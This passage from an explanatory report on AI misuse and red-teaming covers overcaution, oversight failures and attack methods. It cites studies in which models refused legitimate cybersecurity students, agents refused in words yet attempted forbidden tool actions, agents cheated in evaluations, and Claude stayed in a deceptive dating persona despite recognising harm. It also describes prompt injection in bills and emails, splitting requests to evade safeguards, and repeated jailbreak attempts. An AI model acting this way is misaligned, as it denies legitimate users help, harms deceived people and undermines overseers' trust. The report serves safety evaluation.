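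Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added the components instead so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still score above zero. The drawback is that the score only ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

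The share of actors who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw people ask for relatively less help with writing malware and phishing messages, and more with exploring networks and extracting data from them. This shift makes a real increase plausible, but its share of the 23-point rise is unknown.

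Most of the actors were still using Claude to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk actor of any technique. Some of that gap may come from the scoring itself, which gives lateral movement one of the highest weights.

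The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it explained only about 7% of the variation. The median actor used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the espionage group from September 2025, used 30 and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. Technical skill did not predict risk much better. It also didn't matter whether people worked through the chat window or through Claude Code, which 80% of them used.

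GTG-1002 stood out because its framework let Claude link one stage of an attack to the next and decide what to do along the way, with little human help. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, and a list of the techniques used wouldn't show that the group was working on 30 targets at once.

This explains one case well, but it is only one case, and Anthropic's own staff assigned the score. The operations of 2026 give the explanation some support, since many of those attackers also ran their agents through frameworks. Some used PentAGI, a framework anyone can download, or something derived from it. If that continues, orchestration will also stop distinguishing the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

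### Fraud

Some frauds combine synthetic content with autonomous misuse. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. It wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per real person. Users had to pay after using up their quota.

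About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to handle video calls and other things that Claude couldn't do. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible within a conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

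More conventional scammers use AI to write better messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes investment and romance scams whose operators used ChatGPT to write opening messages that were more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. Scammers who clone faces and voices can take far larger sums at once. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) mentions an employee who transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

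Nobody has a reliable total for losses from deepfakes. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) counts 1,567 separate incidents in 2025 and $1.28 billion in reported losses. More than 80% of the incidents had no loss figure, so the company infers that actual losses are probably far greater. That may be right, but Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, and an incident with no loss figure may have involved a large loss or none. About a fifth of the incidents involved sexual imagery, which is often not about money.

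### Sexual imagery

Sexual deepfakes harm the people in them whether or not anyone is deceived, so the number of images is a better measure of the damage than it is for political fakes. The best-documented case involves Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok posts images directly on the social network X, and around the end of 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs and asking it to undress the people in them.

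The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. The group judged about 65% of the sample to be sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children (The New York Times, 2026). From these figures, it estimated that Grok had posted 3 million sexualised images, of which around 23,000 depicted children (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026).

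The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate for children is less precise than the other. With a sample this large, the 65% share is accurate to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also used AI to help sort the images, which adds errors that a larger sample would not remove. The New York Times separately analyzed 525,000 Grok images from the first week of January. It used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The people depicted included actresses and apparently ordinary users of X.

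The European research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and that 81% of those people were women. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be under 18. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison with the campaign group's figures, but both sets indicate abuse on a very large scale.

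Restrictions made a difference on X. AI Forensics found in an update that the share of images with minimally clothed people had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures, including nudity and sexual acts, so measuring only the public posts would have made the problem look mostly over.

The Grok figures also explain a statistic that several outlets reported in August 2026, that there were 821 deepfake attacks in the first half of the year. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* linked Grok to most of them. The count comes from a Resemble AI report published on 12 August. The count probably draws on the company's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, which collects publicly reported incidents, so it measures press coverage as well as crime. If the company counted the same way as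 before, 821 in six months is only about 5% above the rate for 2025.

The link to Grok is weaker than the headline implies. According to Riverfront Times, Grok accounted for 87% of the synthetic files that researchers could trace to a particular tool, not 87% of the attacks. The report covers roughly 3.46 million files. The campaign group's estimate of 3 million Grok images is almost exactly 87% of that, so the percentage may come entirely from one extrapolation about 11 days on X. Of the 821 attacks, 137 involved sexual imagery without consent.

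The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that works to get child sexual abuse imagery removed from the internet. Its analysts assessed individual files and classed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 as realistic depictions of such abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The charity also helps run a service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. Analysts confirmed more faked or manipulated images through it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Both counts are minimums because they include only what analysts find or children report.

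### Political deception

A political fake does little harm unless people see it and believe it. Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations, and most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The company rated most of the operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, from category 1 (the content stayed in one community on one platform) to category 6.

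| Operation | What the operators produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts, plus forged government documents | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts in at least six languages | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
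| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN | 3 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and fabricated dossiers | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | A cloned activist's account and AI-generated spokespeople | 2 |
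| Kenyan political posts | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Russian state media staff | Articles, captions and scripts for established outlets | None given |

AI has made propaganda very easy to produce, but getting it in front of people remains difficult. The operation with nearly 9,000 articles had almost no readers, while the highest-rated operation had a radio station. Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, also observed in *Cheap Tricks* that some AI-enabled operations rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality content and get minimal engagement.

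The low ratings should be read with some caution, though. Anthropic often catches an operation while its operators are still setting it up. It stopped the French network before the network could build an audience, so the failure doesn't prove that the network would never have found readers. The scale also misses harm to individuals. The Iranian opposition network rated only a 2, but it used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

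In October 2026, OpenAI described two operations that reached readers by borrowing credibility from real people and real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

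CNN found that none of the outlets identified appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments that posed as people's reactions to the news. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports ratings of category 4 for the articles and category 2 for the comments, which got little engagement. The same operators used the same AI tool for both, and the difference was that editors had accepted the articles.

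OpenAI could not establish who was behind Bogus Bylines. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* notes that OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client and couldn't tell whether the people involved had ties to the Iranian government. A news agency story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), nonetheless presented the findings as the latest example of state actors exploiting AI.

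The Russian operation ran a fake research institute, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It hired local people, who apparently did not know who was employing them, to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI rated the operation category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, because of evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. Russian operations may be starting to use such fronts regularly. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had reported on accounts that promoted another self-described expert body, the International Burke Institute.

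The operators' own accounts of their success are unreliable. Their internal reports used misleading calculations to make the campaigns look more effective, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The Russian group asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that the group could take credit for. OpenAI noted that both groups' methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. The models mostly made the work faster and the language more fluent.

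### How many fakes could do harm?

Audience size is easy to count but may be the wrong thing to count. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster took 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and tried to judge which could cause harm. As Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* explains, they asked three questions of each, in order:

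1. Does it create a substantially false understanding, or is it only narrowly inaccurate?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a specific consequence?
3. Are those people able and motivated to act on it?

Of the 112 items, 94 passed the first test, but only 46 (41%) passed all three and had substantive potential to cause specific harm. The other 48 of those 94 were seriously misleading but unlikely to cause specific harm, mostly because too few people believed them. Full Fact thinks the misleading items may still erode trust in information generally. Even among the 46, most of the possible consequences were cumulative, such as a gradual shift in attitudes.

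The link between reach and harm was fairly weak. More than half of the items with over a million views had limited potential for harm, while a fake video of an MP defecting to another party reached far fewer people but came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Harm sometimes depends on whether a fake reaches someone who can act on it. In a more serious case, CNN reported in September 2026 that false, AI-assisted intelligence about nuclear components on a Chinese ship had nearly led the US military to board it.

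These results depend on judgements about potential harm, not on records of actual harm. The sample consists of items that fact-checkers chose to investigate, 63% of them political, and excludes the private frauds and sexual images that never reach a fact-checker, so 41% is not an estimate for AI fakes in general. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of all the charity's fact checks during the study, up from 8% a year earlier.

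### What companies cannot see

An AI company usually sees little beyond what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that malicious operations seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation only because of a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic says it has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happens after an influence operation's content goes live.

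The reports also leave out the figures readers would need to work out what share of users are malicious, or whether misuse is growing faster than use. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it drew its 832 from, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many it banned in October.

The misuse a company detects depends partly on how careless people are. The Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. More careful actors split their work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of one Iranian malware developer's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the developer spread the work over many small sessions. If splitting up the work also defeats detection, the published cases will over-represent careless actors.

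Claims about uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with AI than with other available means, are the hardest to verify. Anthropic writes that several of the 2026 campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed opinion, but no one ran the same operations without AI for comparison. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because such a report advertises its models' power and its staff's vigilance. However, it published several failures of its own safeguards, which a purely promotional document would have left out. Press coverage doesn't resolve the uncertainty. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, repeats the company's findings without independently checking them.

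A banned user's operation can also continue where the company can no longer see it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but by then the platform was finished and running on the service's own premises with locally installed AI models, so Anthropic could not monitor it or shut it down.

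## Why do tests built on single prompts and replies miss these risks?

The simplest safety test sends a model one prompt and grades the reply. It costs little to run, is easy to repeat, and suits a chatbot that only answers questions. But it doesn't cover harm done over many steps or many copies, which is how most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI shut down in 2025 and 2026 did their harm. The case for new methods has five premises, some stronger than others.

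### Harm can lie in the sequence

Reading an internal document and sending an email are each harmless on their own, but together they are a data leak if the document contains passwords and the email goes to a stranger. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a similar example to show why a monitor that judges each step separately cannot detect this kind of failure. Testers therefore have to grade the whole trajectory.

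People can also exploit this gap on purpose. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) put 50 harmful biology questions to seven models. GPT-5 looked the safest when asked directly, answering only 1.3% correctly. When the researchers spread each question over several innocuous-looking requests, that rate rose to between 45% and 51%. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but luck can't explain the whole increase. The Iranian malware developer whom Anthropic caught split up work in much the same way.

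### One request, two kinds of user

A student defending a network and a criminal who wants to write malware may both ask, in the same words, how a piece of malware survives a restart. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms, and they were more likely to refuse students who said they were defenders.

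A test that counts every answer as a failure rewards those refusals, while one that accepts whatever users say about themselves would have let through GTG-1002, the hackers who told Claude they worked for security firms. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical content instead, by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how complex the work is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it.

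This makes the tradeoff explicit, but it still doesn't show who is asking. Testers therefore have to measure both the help attackers get and the help defenders are denied, and an attack success rate covers only the first.

### Who is in the picture, and who sees it

A fake photograph of a politician taking cash may be satire on a comedy site, but it is a serious deception if a network of false accounts posts it as news the night before an election. A grader who sees only the file can't tell the two apart. The grader also can't tell whether a private person in a sexual image agreed to it, or how many people will see it.

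*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of people using them. Single-turn tests can measure the outputs. To learn about the consequences, the paper recommends field tests and closer work with the people a system affects. A developer can't run a field test on a harmful deepfake, so part of this harm will always be easier to study after release.

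### Tools change what a refusal is worth

A chatbot's reply shows whether it refused a request, but an agent can refuse in its reply and still use its tools to act on the request. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for things the models should not do. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it also tried to carry out a forbidden action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused. A test that checked only the final replies would have counted all 211 GPT-5.2 runs as safe.

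Some of those actions may have been exploratory, since the scoring in most fields counted any use of a restricted tool. But *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a different design. It tested five small and mid-sized open models on matched versions of each request, with and without tools. Between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

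Command R 7B had the lowest rate of the five, at 10%, largely because of inactivity rather than caution. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. Its rate might rise if a later version used tools more readily.

### Three calculations

Tools also let an agent check whether a step worked and try again. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has an 80% chance of completing each, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the agent gets three tries at each step, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of finishing the task rises to 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. A tester who allowed only one try at each step would therefore judge the model incapable when retries make it dangerous.

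This calculation assumes that tries are independent, that the agent knows when it has failed, and that a failed try does no damage, such as alerting a defender. Real tries aren't independent. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports how often models succeeded over eight runs of the same auditing tasks. The table compares its figures for Claude Opus 5.5 with the rates expected if tries were independent, given the model's 69% success rate on a single try.

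| Tries | At least one success, observed | At least one success, if independent | All succeed, observed | All succeed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 82% | 97% | 54% | 33% |
| 8 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 44% | 5% |

The model reliably completes some tasks and almost never completes others, so retries help less than the formula implies. *Bank-World* (2026) found a similar split in a Claude Opus model, which passed six of 25 banking tasks on all eight attempts and failed another eight every time. If three tries raised the success rate per step only from 80% to 90%, the ten-step task would succeed about 35% of the time, far below the formula's 92% but still three times the rate without retries.

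If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the attack always works for one request in 100 and never for the others, the average success rate is still 1%, and an attacker who repeats a randomly chosen request 100 times has only a 1% chance of success.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that success rates vary widely between prompts, which makes the average success rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every prompt had the same chance. Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from each refusal and copy what worked for others, but an account ban may stop them after ten attempts.

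Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2, a small and now old model. They sent it 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. An AI evaluator checked whether the replies were specific and convincing. It found no failures when each request was tried once, but at least one failure for half the requests when each was tried 100 times. In a rough manual check, the share was 42%.

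The third calculation covers tests that find no failures. If a model's true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Over 10 million requests, that upper limit would mean 10,000 bad outputs, though the true number could be zero. When a medical trial finds no side effects, researchers calculate the same kind of limit by dividing three by the number of patients. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

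The limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of real requests and the grader catches every failure. Neither is likely. Testers write their own prompts or take them from public lists, which may be in the model's training data. Real misuse comes in clusters, because one jailbreak posted on a forum can produce thousands of failures in a day. The actual failure rate could therefore be well above the limit.

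*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes a partial remedy. The researchers estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful output, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, the method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

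### Failures nobody has listed

These calculations all assume the tester already knows what a failure looks like. A fixed list of prompts can show whether known failures have returned, but it is a poor way to discover new kinds, such as GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of users' voices.

This kind of discovery doesn't require a success rate, because one example is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes such red teaming as an "existence proof".

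This premise is a stronger argument against fixed lists than against single prompts. An inventive tester can find a new failure with one question, while even an elaborate agent test can miss failures its designers did not anticipate. For example, Gupta and colleagues' test checks for 20 forbidden actions and would count any action not on that list as safe. Open-ended searches by experts are better suited to finding unknown failures, though they can't guarantee it.

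### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates from different teams. Both rates must describe the same kind of event and measure it accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition because "success" can mean succeeding on a single attempt or having at least one success in hundreds of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new attack had 392 attempts per request, and the older one had only one. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The researchers also tested repetition on Llama 2 by asking 160 unaltered questions 50 times each with the model's randomness turned up. This worked for 83% of the questions, not far below the 88% that another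 team had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two teams used different judges, so this comparison is approximate.

Accuracy is just as much of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to the AI evaluator. Of 50 replies they inspected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed how many attempts two other attacks could make, which reversed their ranking. The first attack's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%.

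Using the same judge for every model does not solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both actually fail half the time. The judge correctly labels 80% of each system's replies, yet it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%, because its errors are mostly false alarms for one system and missed failures for the other.

The test prompts may also be poor. Researchers who reviewed one set of supposedly harmful prompts found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of its ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited.

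An attack's high success rate may also reveal little about a model's safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that an attack that beats 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones cannot help tell them apart. If it beat 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack would multiply the odds that the model was safe by nine. With ordinary test prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would first have to estimate the real ones on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

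### Testing the model or the system around it

Almost all of these numbers describe models, and Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teamers rarely look beyond the model. They want red teaming to return to its older purpose of questioning a whole plan. Besides testing the model, a red team would follow the product from the first idea to its retirement. It would ask whether the problem needs AI, how users might come to rely too much on the product, whether staff have started ignoring alerts, and what happens to stored data after the system shuts down. Lawyers, managers and experts in the product's field would join the engineers in this work.

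When Cartagena and Teixeira changed only the standing instructions in their tool experiments, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions ranged from 16% to 73%. Adding software that blocked such actions had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, but it reduced leaks of personal data for all six models. A test of the model alone would miss both the danger from careless instructions and the protection from the blocking software.

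The dating studio that used Claude to play invented people is an even clearer case. A tester who examined the whole business would quickly have found the problem, which no single conversation showed.

The proposal's weakness is its breadth. A team that reviews everything from the first idea to retirement is doing much of a company's risk management, and Majumdar and colleagues report no trial showing that it would find more than a narrower team. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a more testable version. It varies the rule that determines which of three AI agents bears a loss, to separate the rule's effect from the model's. However, it does this in a deliberately simple game that is very different from a real company.

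### Is this just cyber red teaming?

If the surrounding system matters this much, computer security specialists may already have most of the methods needed. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and should build on it instead of starting again. Attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or ordinary software. Security teams already know how to imitate particular attackers, agree on rules before a test and report flaws to affected companies. They have also already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

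Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting conventional software. Teams divided this way can miss attacks that need both kinds of expertise, as the successful attack in the July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent did.

On this view, the premise about sequences holds but isn't new, since intruders have always chained small steps together and security teams have long tested for it. Professional testers and criminals have also long used the same tools, but a hired tester has a contract setting out what is allowed, while a model often has only the user's word that the work is authorized. Security methods need more adaptation to account for retries, because an attack on a conventional software flaw often works every time, whereas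 an attack on a model may work once in 100 attempts. For this reason, Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to borrow from cybersecurity, accept that its methods may not fully transfer.

Synthetic content is the strongest case for new methods. Someone can make a sexual deepfake without breaking into anything, the victim may never have used the product, and a software update can't remove the copies. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teams mainly consider harm to organisations, and they recommend bringing in psychologists and sociologists for social harms. These are the right people to add, but they would still need a way to measure the harm.

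The premise about unknown failures applies to every test, including conventional security tests, so it does little to justify any particular new method. Sinha and colleagues' view seems right for most autonomous misuse but much less convincing for synthetic content.

### What single-prompt tests still do well

Some replies are harmful in themselves. If an image generator produces realistic child sexual abuse imagery, or a chatbot gives complete instructions for making a nerve agent, a tester can count a failure without knowing how many people will see the output.

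Single-prompt tests are also good at measuring common failures, but not rare ones. Kaur calculates that 299 clean results can rule out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, if the tests are roughly independent. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that. But if a model could have either of two failure rates, one twice the other and both below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds that it has the higher rate.

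Developers can rerun the same prompts on every new version, with the same judge and number of attempts, which avoids many of the problems of comparing separate studies. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents a test for agents, accepts that fixed prompts are useful for checking replies, though they miss failures that develop during a task. Agent tests often need a check of chat replies as a baseline. Gupta and colleagues could identify refusals that did not carry over to tool use only because they had first recorded what each model refused in chat.

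Cost is a weaker argument for testing only single prompts and replies. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment included more than 17,000 runs with simulated tools and cost about $120 in fees.

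## How are AI agents tested for autonomous misuse?

Testers put an agent in a simulated environment, give it tools and a goal, and check what it has changed by the end. The details depend on whether the threat is a malicious operator directing the agent, an outsider redirecting somebody else's agent by prompt injection, or the agent exceeding its task without being asked. Only the first is autonomous misuse in the strict sense, but testers use much the same setup for all three. An agent that does well against one threat can do badly against another.

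### Three threat models

A malicious operator controls the agent and intends harm, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. To test capability, testers run the agent on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. To test safeguards, they give openly harmful orders to the product with its safeguards in place.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates "uplift", where the model helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where it carries out the attack itself. The researchers test uplift with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are only a rough stand-in for uplift, because no human takes part. The researchers test autonomy with complete attacks in 32 simulated environments.

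To test for prompt injection, a tester gives the agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction in an email, file or tool description, and checks whether the agent obeys it. Experts can also do this to released products. In 2025, a US government team hijacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said the attack could also have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

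An unsanctioned action is one that falls outside the agent's authorised task and that no person requested. When testing for such actions, testers must not request or hint at the harm. They usually set a legitimate but very hard task, leave a forbidden shortcut open and see whether the agent takes it. Refusal training does little to prevent these actions because there is no harmful request to refuse. When designing Astra's safeguards, OpenAI therefore planned separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model.

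### An agent test, step by step

If a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, an attacker could hide an instruction in one of them telling the agent to send money elsewhere. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) uses a similar case, which is simple enough to illustrate a whole test.

The tester first builds the environment, which in this example needs a bank account with a known balance, a folder of bills and a way to make payments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working replicas of more than 50 systems, including PayPal, Slack and Google Workspace, for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. Testers can return a replica to any saved state, so every agent faces the same situation. Building the platform and its tasks took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months.

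Having another AI model make up the tools' replies takes less work. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, simulated 914 tools across 30 services this way. The made-up replies can contain mistakes, though, and a capable agent may notice them.

The tester then gives the agent access to the folder and the payment system, and asks it to pay December's bill. The same environment can also test for misuse by a malicious operator, if the tester asks the agent to steal the money instead. The tester has to write down what the agent may and may not do, because otherwise nobody can say afterwards that it exceeded its task.

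The tester then sets a budget of time, steps, tokens and attempts. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a larger computing budget raises scores and also changes how fast frontier models seem to improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026 AISI researchers said that without a token limit, success rates would be too high to estimate reliably how long a task the models could handle.

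While the agent works, software records its trajectory, including its reasoning if the developer allows access to it. Evaluators need this record because an agent can reach the right answer by cheating, and AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. They can rarely read the whole record, since a typical successful run on AISI's newest range used about 73 million tokens. The institute has therefore released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators find the parts worth investigating.

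A program then checks the end state. In the bill test, it searches the bank's records for a payment to the attacker. Chen and colleagues wrote such a check for every attack in their collection. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out the harmful action and then refused.

Testers often use AI judges to decide whether a message was deceptive or a disclosure was justified, because programs can't easily check this. Jung and colleagues read all 192 runs that their judges had labelled harmful and found no sign that the attacking system had gamed the scoring. Because they read only those runs, they could not find harm that the judges had missed.

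Finally, experts judge severity. The program can record that $5,000 left the account, but an expert has to decide how much that matters and whether the company's bank would have stopped the payment. In a cyber test, a specialist has to judge whether the agent's code would work against a real target or only looks dangerous.

### Why testers score partial progress

Suppose two agents each take the bill test 20 times and never send the attacker any money. The first ignores the planted instruction, while the second looks up the attacker's account and prepares the transfer every time but gets the account number wrong. Both have an attack success rate of 0%, even though only the first is safe to use.

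In Zhu and Yang's study, published in August 2026, the red team writes down a reference path before the test, which is a series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The team then measures how far along this path the agent gets. An attack still counts as successful only if it achieves the goal.

The main use of the partial scores is to improve the attacks. An AI model writes the planted instructions, and it learns more when near misses earn partial scores than when every failure scores zero. In a simulated Slack workplace in AgentDojo, a widely used agent test, this method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic alternative.

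A low score can also reflect weak ability, just as Command R 7B's low rate reflected inactivity. Zhu and Yang therefore recommend judging an agent on honest tasks as well as attacks.

Partial scores are useful for finding where an attack stalls, but they are poor estimates of risk. An agent that reaches the attacker's goal by a route other than the reference path may get little credit for the steps along the way. Some steps on the reference path, such as reading the payment history, may also be part of the honest task. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of harm, because the last step may be the hardest.

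### Hostile users and planted instructions

Chen and colleagues' collection has 6,682 tasks in 14 fields, such as finance and customer service. Of these tasks, 3,876 are attacks and the rest are ordinary tasks. An attack is "direct" if the user is the attacker and "indirect" if an outsider planted the harmful instruction.

Even the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of cases. Google's development kit was the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. Direct attacks were most successful against OpenClaw, an agent framework, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where they succeeded 59.6% of the time.

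Agents were warier of instructions in emails and web pages than of instructions in their own tools or "skills", which are packaged guidance that an agent loads for a particular job. They were also more careful with payments and shopping than with email and calendars. They were better at refusing to produce sexual or weapons-related content than at preventing a data leak that developed over several steps, as one would expect if developers had trained them mostly on chat.

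These rates don't measure how often ordinary users would be harmed. Chen and colleagues had an AI attacker refine each attack on a stand-in agent and kept those that worked, so the attacks in the collection are unusually effective. But a real attacker could refine an attack against the actual target, which might work even better.

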